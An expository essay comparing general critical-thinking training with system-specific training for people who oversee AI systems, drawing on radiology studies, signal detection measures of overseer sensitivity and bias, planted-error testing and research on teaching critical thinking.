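# Preparing people to oversee AI: general critical skills or training on the specific system

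## What overseers of AI do and what training can give them

Overseers of AI are people assigned to check what an AI system produces or does, and to correct it, stop it or call for help when it goes wrong. Hospitals and air traffic services already depend on them, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for systems it classes as high-risk. People disagree about how best to prepare overseers. Some would teach general skills, such as critical judgement and a feel for probability, while others would train them on the specific system and task they will oversee.

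A radiologist on an emergency shift is reading a CT scan of a patient who fell and hit her head. Software has already searched the images for bleeding inside the skull and put a coloured patch over a spot near the midline. The spot may be blood, in which case the patient may need a neurosurgeon soon, or it may be a harmless calcium deposit. There may also be a second, thinner bleed that the software failed to mark. The radiologist has to decide what the scan shows and sign a report, and can accept, override or ignore the software's finding.

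Radiologists and software both make mistakes when looking for bleeds on head scans, but mostly different ones. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025) compared three commercial products with radiologists at 67 medical organisations in Moscow, using 3,409 head scans, of which 1,101 showed a bleed. The software missed 45 bleeds, all of which the radiologists caught, and the radiologists missed 12, all of which the software flagged. The software also raised 293 false alarms, compared with the radiologists' four. The radiologists could view the software's output while writing their reports but didn't have to, so some may never have opened it. Even so, the 12 misses show that overseers can fail by not using correct output, as well as by following output that is wrong.

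### The job and its varieties

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate effort by people to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because the effort is deliberate, someone has to give the role to a particular person, train that person and fit the role into an organisation. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm rarer or milder, so a person who only signs off at the end of the process contributes little.

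Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for an overseer to succeed. In a handover, the overseer takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder because the overseer has to notice that an output is wrong while the system carries on as usual. Synergy requires the overseer to rely on the system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, well enough that the pair does better than either would alone.

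Oversight covers several different jobs. A radiologist corrects the AI's outputs one scan at a time, with minutes to think about each. An air traffic controller whose software predicts collisions has to watch continuously, because the aircraft keep moving, and be ready to take over at short notice, sometimes by switching off a function and going back to manual procedures.

Auditors review many results together, which lets them find patterns that no single scan would show. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, radiologists reviewed the results of software that detects bleeding, used at a British company that reads scans remotely, and sorted its 69 false alarms and 16 misses by cause. Patient movement explained 21 of the false alarms and tumours another 15. Auditing matters even more where no person reads each case. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays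 by artificial intelligence* considers software that would report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist, and suggests that radiologists read a random sample of those X-rays so that the hospital would notice if performance slipped.

Raters judge a language model's answers while a developer is still training it. They mark which of two answers is better, or whether one is acceptable, and the developer trains the model on their verdicts. A rater's mistake can therefore affect the answers many people get. Gaube and colleagues define oversight in terms of systems in use, which excludes raters, but raters need the same basic ability as overseers to recognise a bad answer.

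Legal scholarship on the AI Act also distinguishes overseers by their influence on the decision. A first-degree overseer's judgment could change the initial outcome, while a second-degree overseer reviews the decision afterwards and can only correct or reverse it. For example, a radiologist who reads a new scan is a first-degree overseer, and a senior colleague who audits past reports is a second-degree one. The two may need different training. A doctor who works with a diagnostic system has to know medicine, but an auditor who looks for bias across thousands of its recommendations may benefit more from advanced statistics than from a full medical education.

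### Four things that preparation can supply

According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), the role typically goes either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, whose training is in detecting AI failures. It helps to divide the possible preparation more finely:

- Subject expertise is the ability to do or judge the underlying work without the AI, such as reading a head scan.
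- System-specific training is instruction and practice on one AI system doing one task, including its known errors.
- AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems in general work and fail.
- General reasoning training covers critical thinking, probability or awareness of bias, without reference to any subject or AI system.

In the scan case, overseers rely mostly on subject expertise from day to day. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial detector on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva without showing the doctors its results. Measured against the senior radiologists' final reports, the software found 84% of the bleeds and the residents, doctors still in specialist training, found 96.4%. The software also raised 101 false alarms, including 35 over thickened membranes, 16 over dense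 masses and 10 over calcium deposits. Radiologists seldom mistake these for blood because they know what each looks like. Someone who knew no anatomy could not tell the difference, even with excellent critical habits.

The Geneva results also show weaknesses in the software that a radiologist could learn about only by becoming familiar with that product. The software missed six of the eight chronic subdural bleeds, which are collections of older blood between the brain and its outer membrane. It also missed 19 acute ones between 2 and 5 mm thick, mainly along the folds of membrane that separate parts of the brain. Eight chronic cases are few, but other hospitals with the same software had reported similar weaknesses. A radiologist who knows this will put little weight on "no bleed detected" for an elderly patient who fell three weeks ago, and she will check the folds twice. She would not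 learn where this product fails from medical training alone. Even with that training, she might miss similar bleeds herself, since two of the three subdural bleeds that the residents missed were thin ones along one of those folds.

Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* warns that imaging models can degrade when scanners, protocols or patient populations change, and that many institutions have no lasting system for detecting this. The list of known errors dates from the old scanner and may no longer apply. Each individual scan looks ordinary to an expert. But an overseer with some AI literacy knows that a model can fail when its inputs stop resembling its training data, so if flags become less common in the weeks after the change, she has a reason to report it.

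Radiologists need general reasoning when the image does not settle whether there is a bleed. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* tested a bleed detector in a trauma department. It caught at least 90% of the bleeds and correctly cleared at least 90% of the scans without one, yet only 56.7% of its flags were right. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 120 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, a detector that is right 90% of the time in both groups flags 108 of those 120, but also 88 of the 880 scans without a bleed. Only 108 of its 196 flags, or about 55%, are right. A radiologist who hears "90% accurate" and takes a doubtful flag to mean a 90% chance of a bleed has made a mistake about probability, which knowing anatomy or the product's weak spots will not correct.

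In practice, these kinds of preparation overlap. A good course on one product also teaches some AI literacy, and medical schools teach some probability. The examples show that each kind of preparation could catch an error the others would miss, but they don't show how often that happens, which someone with a limited training budget needs to know.

### The two positions

Few people would ask someone with no medical knowledge to review head scans, so the argument is mostly about what additional training should cover.

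Those who favour general training argue that nobody can know in advance which systems and errors an overseer will face. When a vendor updates its product, the list of known errors goes out of date. Pedrini and colleagues do not assume that later versions of the software would behave like the one they tested. A hospital may also send its night scans to an outside firm that uses a different system. Newer AI systems act by themselves over many steps, and Gaube and colleagues expect combinations of them to behave in ways that are hard to interpret. Instructors can drill only the errors that somebody has already seen or imagined, but the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that industrial automation tends to leave humans the cases its designers did not foresee. Supporters of general training would therefore teach skills that still apply when the system changes: asking for evidence,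 noticing when something does not fit, and being willing to say so.

Those who favour specific training argue that people's skills are mostly limited to the kind of material they learned on. A radiologist spots a thin bleed because she has read a great many scans, some with thin bleeds, and has found out afterwards whether she was right. A graduate of a critical thinking course knows that she should question the software but not which of its outputs to question. She may object more often to right and wrong outputs alike, which takes time without helping patients. Future failures are also somewhat more predictable than advocates of general training suggest. The Geneva detector's weaknesses had already turned up in other hospitals, with scanners from other manufacturers, so a radiologist who had studied the earlier failures would have had a fair idea of the later ones.

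Both arguments rest on assumptions about transfer, the use of something learned in one setting in another. Transfer ranges from near to far as the settings become less alike. A radiologist shows near transfer if learning one detector's typical misses helps them cope with its next version. A student shows far transfer if they learn about base rates from classroom puzzles and, a year later, discount a doubtful flag on a head scan. The distance is greater when the subject differs, the problem looks different, more time has passed, or nobody reminds the learner that the old lesson applies.

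The case for general training depends on far transfer being fairly common, because a general course helps overseers only if they can apply its lessons in situations the teacher never mentioned. The case for system-specific training requires only near transfer. If practice on one version of a system taught nothing useful about the next, training would have to start again with every update, and its advocates would have conceded the main point. An experiment can test both claims by training one group each way, then giving both groups an unfamiliar system with unfamiliar errors.

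### Automation bias

Either kind of training has to contend with automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The clearest experimental estimate in that review comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, to build trust, and then wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

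Experience helped, but the experts still got more than half of those images wrong. The figures can't be taken as a forecast for the clinic, because the AI was simulated and erred on 30% of the later images, whereas the Moscow products were wrong on about 10% of scans in a different task. The experiment does show that readers who can do the work may not do it once a plausible answer is on the screen, which is evidence against the view that subject expertise is enough. It doesn't favour either side of the training dispute, since the remedy could be a general warning about bias or practice on cases where this particular system is wrong.

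Radiologists' own accounts are quite different from the experiment's results. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans with an AI bleed detector. Four said they looked less thoroughly when the AI found nothing, and two said they trusted it when it contradicted their first impression. Working radiologists may resist a tool with frequent false alarms better than the readers in the experiment resisted theirs, or people may be poor judges of their own automation bias, but a survey cannot determine which explanation is right.

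### Limits that training does not remove

A well-prepared overseer can still fail for reasons that training does not address. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report a proposal that an effective overseer needs enough control over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. Training can help overseers interpret the facts, but it cannot give them the authority to override the system, and it does little about an interface that hides information they need or an employer who rewards speed.

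In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, several radiologists commented that the AI's output was late or missing when they dictated their reports. Only 12 of the 65 found false alarms rare enough to be acceptable, 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the software, and just 13 wanted more training or feedback. People do not always know what would help them, but the low demand for training and feedback suggests that many of these radiologists attributed their difficulties to something else.

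Overseers can also lose the skills they gained in training while doing the job. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that overseers stay competent by practicing tasks that the AI now does for them, and that a radiologist with a very accurate system will gradually shift from judging the image to confirming the system's output. The article gives no data on radiologists to support this, but the mammogram experiment makes the shift plausible.

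All of this makes a training programme hard to evaluate. Even an excellent course will look useless if the AI's output arrives after the radiologist has signed the report, while a cut in the hospital's caseload in the same month will make a poor course look effective. To isolate the effect of training, an evaluator has to compare trained and untrained overseers who have the same time, authority and interface.

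## How to measure whether training has made a better overseer

An evaluator who has set up that comparison still has to decide what to count. The number of wrong outputs each group catches, the obvious measure, can't be used to tell whether training has improved people's judgement, which is what a hospital paying for a course wants. That number also rises if training only makes people object more often to everything.

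In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory, a psychological method for studying decisions made on uncertain evidence, to separate an overseer's sensitivity from her response bias. Sensitivity is how well she tells wrong outputs from right ones. Response bias is how readily she objects, given how strong the evidence of an error seems to her. Langer et al. apply both ideas to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, but point out that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. Judging accuracy needs a standard too, because scoring an overseer requires an independent verdict on each output, such as the senior radiologists' final reports in the Geneva study.

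### Sensitivity and response bias

The calculation starts from two proportions. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer objects to. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right outputs that she objects to. (False alarms in this section are the overseer's mistakes, not the software's.)

The theory assumes that every output leaves the overseer with some impression of how suspect it is. Wrong outputs look more suspect on average, but the two groups overlap, since some errors look fine and some correct outputs look odd. If both sets of impressions form bell curves of the same width, and the overseer objects whenever an impression passes a certain threshold, then H and F are enough to work out how far apart the curves lie and where she has put the threshold. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

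d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. A tenth lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations left of the middle, so z(0.10) is −1.28. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is zero for someone who objects to right and wrong outputs equally often. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. It is positive when the overseer is reluctant to object and negative when she objects readily.

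Benk and Miller's own experiment shows that c can change without a significant change in d′. They asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, some with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who received the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than people working alone. Their c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on how the system presented its advice. Neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups, so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the effect of the recommendations. Participants were looking for themes, not errors by the AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well people oversee AI.

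### A worked example

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. Three groups of overseers each check every output. One group has had no training, another has taken a course that only made its members more suspicious, and the third has practised on this system's errors.

| Group | H | F | d′ | c | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
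| Untrained | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 | 25 | 95 |
| Suspicion course | 0.69 | 0.22 | 1.27 | 0.14 | 34 or 35 | 209 |
| Practice on the system | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.99 | 0.29 | 38 | 95 |

The suspicion course makes people more likely to object, but no better at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Its graduates catch over a third more errors than the untrained group, but they also raise more than twice as many false alarms, and the two groups' sensitivity is the same apart from rounding. An evaluator who counted only caught errors would judge the course a success, and would give a perfect score to an overseer who objected to all 1,000 outputs.

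Overall accuracy is no better as a measure. The untrained group judges 88% of the outputs correctly and the practised group 89%, and few managers would pay for training that made so small a difference. Someone who accepted every output would score 95%, because 95% of the outputs are right.

The last group's c falls from 0.64 to 0.29 even though these overseers object to right outputs exactly as often as before. This happens because c is measured from the midpoint between the curves, and the midpoint moved when the curves moved further apart. A lower c therefore doesn't prove that overseers have become more suspicious, so an evaluator should report H and F alongside d′ and c.

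### When more suspicion is worth its cost

A course that only makes people more suspicious can still be worthwhile. In the example, it leads them to catch nine or ten more errors but raise 114 more false alarms, or about 12 for each additional error caught. That is worthwhile if a missed error does more than 12 times the harm of a false alarm. If each objection takes five minutes to check, the hospital spends about an hour of staff time for each additional error caught. Most hospitals would accept that to find a bleed in a patient's head, but few would do so to find a spelling mistake in an appointment letter.

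Mistaken objections do more harm when nobody reviews them. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies, and an overseer whose decision is final may replace a right output with a wrong one. In the example, nearly all of the additional objections concern outputs that were right. Colleagues may also stop taking the objections seriously when only about one in seven is justified.

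Even where more suspicion helps, a course may be an expensive way to produce it. A manager could just tell overseers to flag anything doubtful, much as some instructions to jurors make them more suspicious of good and bad evidence alike. It would be sensible, then, for the evaluation to include a group that receives only that instruction. If that group does as well as people who took the course, the money for the course could be spent on something else.

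Testing people before and after a course doesn't show whether the course helped unless an untrained group takes the same tests, because people may improve anyway. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people in every group, including the one without AI, were more sensitive in the second half of the session than in the first. If they had heard a lecture at half-time, a researcher could easily have credited it with the improvement.

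### A test in three parts

A high d′ on familiar errors doesn't show how overseers will cope with unfamiliar ones. To compare general with system-specific training, an evaluator needs to test overseers on three kinds of material:

- **Errors like those practised.** The overseers see new examples of error types that the course covered. For the Geneva detector, these might be thin bleeds along the membrane folds, on scans that the trainees have not seen.
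- **New kinds of error in the same system.** The course designers have to hold some known error types back from the teaching, for instance the detector's false flags on calcium deposits.
- **A changed or different system.** This could be an updated version or a rival product, with its own right and wrong outputs.

Overseers should be randomly assigned to general training, system-specific training or no training, and every group should take all three parts of the test. If general training works, the people who received it will beat the untrained group on new errors and on the changed system. People trained on the specific system should beat the untrained group on the errors they practised and, if there is near transfer, on an updated version of that system.

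Suppose the practised group in the example falls back to a hit rate of 0.50 on new kinds of error. The correct outputs come from the same system, so F is still 0.10, and d′ drops from 1.99 to 1.28. On these errors the group does no better than people with no training. If 30 of the 50 errors were of practised types and 20 were new, the group would catch about 33, for a combined d′ of about 1.68. An evaluator who reported only that figure would miss that the whole benefit came from the practised types.

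If a general course raised the hit rate to 0.60 on every kind of error, with F still at 0.10, its graduates would catch 30 of the 50 errors, whatever the mix of types. The practised group would do better if 20 or more of the errors were of types it had practised, and worse if fewer were. These numbers are also invented, and a general course might not achieve even this modest gain. The example still shows that the right choice depends partly on how many of the errors in future work the instructors can foresee, which a test of overseers cannot determine.

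*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory study in which students searched displays of 12 letters for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. The experimenters added 50 displays that always contained a target, and showed the students afterwards where it was. When all the added targets were the same letter, students became better at finding that letter in the ordinary displays, but no better at finding the other. In a further experiment that tracked eye movements, students looked earlier at shapes resembling the letter added most often, but did not inspect more of each display. Letter searches are very different from overseeing AI, but a test that used only the added letter would have suggested that the students had become better at searching in general.

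### Planting errors

Real work makes poor test material because it may contain few errors and nobody knows where all of them are. Evaluators can get round this by planting known errors among real outputs. Becker and colleagues describe a similar method, Threat Image Projection, which many countries require in airport baggage screening. The system inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of travellers' bags and immediately notifies screeners when they find one. Airports use the results to monitor individual screeners and give more training to those who fall below a standard.

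In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's judgements to test the people checking them. The system, also called EduPanel, uses a language model to score teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience each rated 12 videos on ten qualities without seeing the AI's scores. They then saw the AI's score and reasoning for each rating, said on a five-point scale how far they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers had told them that the AI could be wrong, but not that some of its scores had been faked.

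The analysis covered 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's real score, and 80 scores that were about right. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning they marked clear disagreement, and they disagreed with 10% of the correct scores. Their d′ is therefore z(0.44) − z(0.10), or about 1.13, slightly below that of the untrained group in the invented example. The value of c is about 0.72, so the experts were fairly reluctant to object.

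Because the experts gave graded answers, Dong and colleagues could also compare planted errors with correct scores without choosing a cut-off for disagreement. In a randomly chosen pair of one planted error and one correct score, the experts agreed less with the planted error 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, that corresponds to a d′ of about 1.04, close to the figure from the hit and false-alarm rates. Graded answers are a useful check on d′ because they depend less on each person's cut-off for disagreement.

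Sensitivity also depended on how obvious the planted errors were. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. At the same false-alarm rate, d′ is about 0.73 for the smaller errors and 1.41 for the larger ones. An evaluator could nearly double a group's apparent skill by planting larger errors, so tests before and after a course need errors that are equally hard to spot.

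The experts revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without acting on it. That is a fair description, but the experts didn't necessarily fail. They had already rated each video themselves, so they could reject a bad AI score and reasonably leave their own rating alone. In a workplace where the AI's output stands unless somebody changes it, the same behaviour would let the error through. A test of overseers should therefore record both whether they notice an error and what they do about it.

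Dong and colleagues didn't train anybody, so their study offers a method and a baseline but no evidence about courses. The answer key is also open to question because a single researcher decided the correct scores after seeing the AI's comments. However, detection was almost the same when the team used the experts' own blind ratings as the standard.

### How many errors to plant

When a test has few planted errors, people can score well by luck. An overseer who catches half of all errors in the long run will catch seven or more out of ten about 17% of the time. In a class of 30 such overseers, about five on average would score at least 70% even if they had learned nothing. Ten errors may be enough to compare large groups, but they give little information about any one person.

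Perfect scores are also a problem, because z has no finite value for a proportion of 0 or 1. A common remedy, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) used in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, is to replace a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. Someone who catches ten errors out of ten gets a hit rate of 0.95, and someone who catches 20 out of 20 gets 0.975. With F at 0.10, their d′ values are 2.93 and 3.24, though both caught every error. Evaluators should test everyone on the same number of errors and make the test hard enough that few people catch them all.

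### Rare errors are easier to miss

Making a large share of the test outputs wrong would supply enough errors, but people behave differently when errors are common. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, including searches of medical images and simulated baggage. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one than when about half the displays contained a target. The shift in c was large, averaging 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean the published average is too high. Professionals such as radiologists and security officers did not differ significantly from novices.

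People who label images for AI systems show the same pattern. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), individual labellers missed more than half of the targets when targets made up 10% of the images. Combining several people's votes did not help, because a majority vote is less accurate than a single opinion when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

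Suppose the practised group achieved its hit rate of 0.76 and false-alarm rate of 0.10 on a test in which half the outputs were wrong. Back at work, where errors are rare, its members become more reluctant to object, and H falls to 0.50 and F to about 0.02 (these figures are invented too). Their d′ is still 1.99, so the training has lasted in the sense that they can tell right from wrong as well as before. They also raise few false alarms. But they now miss half the errors, the same share as the untrained group in the original example. A hospital that relied on the 76% from the test would seriously overestimate its patients' safety.

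Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to lapses of attention. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays. If they are right, a short test would overstate how well overseers perform for another reason, since most people can concentrate for half an hour when they know somebody is scoring them.

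Testing at the real error rate would be better, but it is often impractical. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, so a test with 50 cancers would need more than 12,000 mammograms. Planting a few errors across several months of ordinary work is more realistic.

Planting errors changes the work somewhat, though. Becker and colleagues concluded that adding targets helped because it made targets seem more common. False alarms did not increase in their experiments, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work in which bursts of frequent targets raised both detections and false alarms. All groups in a comparison should therefore receive planted errors at the same rate. The evaluator should also be wary of telling overseers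 after each output whether they were right, unless they get such feedback in their normal work. Caruso and colleagues found that immediate feedback made people even more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that most displays had none.

### Planted errors may be unlike real ones

Researchers who plant errors must be sure that they are errors, which favours ones that are easy to verify. Dong and colleagues kept only those that an expert could confirm from the video itself, without outside knowledge. But in one video the narrator made a real mistake that took outside knowledge to catch, placing the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first rated the video, although the AI caught the mistake. The mistake was in the video, not in the AI's output, but overseers can miss an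 AI's factual errors for the same reason, and testing them with the planted errors could not have revealed this weakness.

Overseers may also learn to recognise which errors were planted. If planted errors differ from real ones in wording or size, overseers can easily spot them without any skill at the job, and practising on them would raise scores without making anyone safer. The best source is real errors from the system's past work, if the organisation has kept them. If it has to invent some, the evaluator can compare hit rates on real and invented errors, and should be suspicious if training improves only the rate for invented ones.

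### Confidence after a course

Many courses end with a questionnaire that asks participants whether they feel better prepared. The answers may help the organisers improve the course, but they are weak evidence of skill. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. People readily recognised the code as faulty when the checks failed, but they often missed the silent defects and were still highly confident.

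These people were still checking, but some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. An evaluator who counted checks or measured time spent would have credited them with careful work. Dissanayake and colleagues did not test a training course, so their study does not show whether one would widen or narrow the gap between confidence and skill. An evaluator can find out by asking overseers how sure they are of each verdict in tests before and after the course. If their confidence rises as much on the errors they miss as on those they catch, the course has made them more confident but no better at the job.

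## Teaching general reasoning and critical thinking

Critics of general reasoning training expect it to make people more suspicious and nothing else, as the hypothetical suspicion course does. Supporters expect it to improve people's sensitivity. Psychologists and educators have tried such training on schoolchildren, students and amateur forecasters, and the results give some support to each side.

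### What the courses contain

Critical thinking courses usually teach students to analyze arguments by separating a claim from the reasons for it and looking for unstated assumptions. For example, sending a patient home because the software reports "No bleed detected" assumes that the software can detect the kind of bleed she is likely to have.

Many courses also try to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to gather and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. Students practise looking for disconfirming evidence by asking what they would expect to see if they were wrong, then checking for it. They may also learn to "consider the opposite" by assuming that their conclusion is false and listing possible reasons. A radiologist who has accepted that the patch flagged by the software is blood would ask what else could look like that, and how the image would differ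 if it were calcium.

Lessons on probability cover base rates and calibration. A base rate is how often something happens in similar cases. In the trauma department where 56.7% of the detector's flags were right, a radiologist who knew that figure could start from it and adjust for what she saw on the scan. People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 80% of the judgements they feel 80% sure of are correct.

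Telling people about their biases is the easiest way to teach critical thinking, but experiments suggest it is also the least effective. Courses work better when they teach a procedure, such as considering why the opposite might be true, and let people practise it with feedback.

### Skills, dispositions and flexibility

Someone can know how to look for disconfirming evidence but rarely do it. Educators therefore distinguish critical thinking skills, or what a person can do, from dispositions such as open-mindedness, or what a person tends to do without a reminder.

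People use "flexibility" for both a skill and a disposition. Psychologists who write about cognitive flexibility usually mean the skill of switching between ways of looking at a problem. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), a study of people who forecast world events, reports that the best forecasters were better at this, as well as at inductive reasoning and pattern detection, and lists open-mindedness separately. An employer who wants flexible staff may mean a willingness to change course, which is closer to open-mindedness. The radiologist needs the skill to see that a bright spot could be either blood or calcium, and the disposition to give up her first reading when the evidence goes against it.

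It is less clear that a course can teach the disposition. In *How to teach critical thinking*, the psychologist Daniel Willingham suggests that a liking for effortful thinking is partly a matter of personality. He says it may be teachable, but there is little research on the question. It is also uncertain how much the disposition matters. The 2015 study identified open-mindedness as a key predictor of accuracy, but over four years of the same forecasting tournaments, cognitive ability significantly predicted who did well, while measures of open-minded thinking and perseverance did not.

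### Is critical thinking general?

Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, argued that critical thinking is a general capacity that students can learn in one context, abstract, and apply in others. Some principles clearly hold in every subject, such as the rule that a claim and its denial can't both be true. Ennis thought teachers could present the principles of critical thinking on their own, explain them within a subject, or build them into a subject without naming them.

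John McPeck objected in 1981 that thinking is always about something, in some context and for some purpose, and that a course in thinking as such therefore has nothing definite to teach. Willingham's version of the objection is more psychological. Carl Hendrick, an English teacher who has written against general thinking lessons, quotes him as saying that students who are often told to look at an issue from several perspectives will learn that they ought to, but won't be able to if they know little about the issue.

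Ennis's side can accept much of this. In 1990 a panel of philosophers and educators described critical thinking skills as applying across subjects, but agreed that using them well sometimes requires knowledge of the subject. In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, Willingham says that critical thinking can be taught, though what counts as effective thinking varies from one domain to another. The two sides still disagree about how far people apply the principles to new subjects without help.

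Schools have often hoped that skills learned in one subject would transfer to others, and been disappointed. The Hechinger Report, an American education news site, describes research in which students who had studied Latin did no better on tests than students who hadn't. A 2018 meta-analysis of many studies found that learning to program improved reasoning and mathematics, but the gains were much smaller in studies with good control groups.

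Hendrick's own main example is weaker. He describes experiments from the 1960s in which air traffic controllers, who track many aircraft at once, did no better than anyone else at remembering shapes and colours. A reader of his article replied that there was only one such study, which tested eight young military observers, not controllers. Even if Hendrick's account is right, remembering shapes is not critical thinking, so we can infer little from the result about whether people can learn to weigh evidence in general.

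Weather forecasters are a better example, since calibration is part of what the courses teach. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) points out that forecasters are well calibrated about the chance of rain but overconfident when they answer general knowledge questions. Yet it also cites evidence that statistics courses, and graduate training in psychology and medicine, lead people to use more statistics and logic on everyday problems. These findings may be compatible, because forecasters get daily feedback on one kind of question, whereas statistics students learn an explicit rule and apply it to many different examples, which probably makes it easier to recognise a new case where it applies.

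### Results from schools and universities

In 2015 Abrami and colleagues published a large meta-analysis, *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023), a review from the Technical University of Munich, reports the meta-analysis's figures. On tests of general critical thinking, the mean effect across 341 results was 0.30 standard deviations, so the average student who received the teaching did better than about 62% of those who did not. On tests of critical thinking within a particular subject, the mean effect across 97 results was 0.57 standard deviations, so the average taught student did better than about 72% of the others.

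Students gained almost twice as much when the test stayed within a subject, which seems to support McPeck. But the two averages come from different sets of results, and the table includes no significance test of the difference. Subject tests may also have been closer to what the teacher had just covered. The kind of test made a significant difference to the results, so an unknown part of the gap may come from how researchers and teachers wrote the questions.

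Other figures in the table support Ennis. Courses that taught critical thinking explicitly, without any particular topic, had a mean effect of 0.26. Courses that taught it explicitly through a subject reached 0.29, and those that left it implicit in the subject reached 0.23. Courses that combined general principles with a subject had the largest effect, at 0.38, though the differences among the four types were not significant. The 0.26 suggests that topic-free teaching has some benefit, but the outcome was a general critical thinking test, which is what a topic-free course prepares students for. The result is therefore mostly evidence of near transfer, and an overseer needs to apply the lessons to tasks less like the course.

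Overseers are also older than most of the students. The mean effect was 0.21 for graduate students and other adults (17 results) and 0.20 in health and medical education (29 results). These figures don't differ significantly from those for children, but a hospital has no reason to expect more than the average effect. These effects also can't be converted into d′. An effect of 0.30 measures how far a group's scores moved relative to the spread of students' test scores, not how many more of an AI system's errors its members would catch.

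Longer programmes have not clearly done better. *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?* (2016), another meta-analysis, concludes that students' critical thinking skills and dispositions improve substantially over a normal college education, but that promoting critical thinking across a whole curriculum does not necessarily add long-term gains. Employers who hire graduates may therefore already have much of the benefit that general critical thinking training could provide.

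### An hour of probability training

Some of the best evidence for general training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team of university researchers who competed in four forecasting tournaments for the American intelligence community between 2011 and 2015. Each year, volunteers chose questions from a set of 100 to 150 and gave probabilities for events such as Russia testing an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned new volunteers to training or no training. The training took no more than an hour and covered base rates, how to update a belief on new evidence, the value of averaging independent estimates, and common biases in judging probability.

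The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with two possible outcomes, a single forecast scores

B = 2(p − o)²

where p is the probability given to the event, and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50% scores 0.50 every time. The project averaged each volunteer's score over all the days that a question was open.

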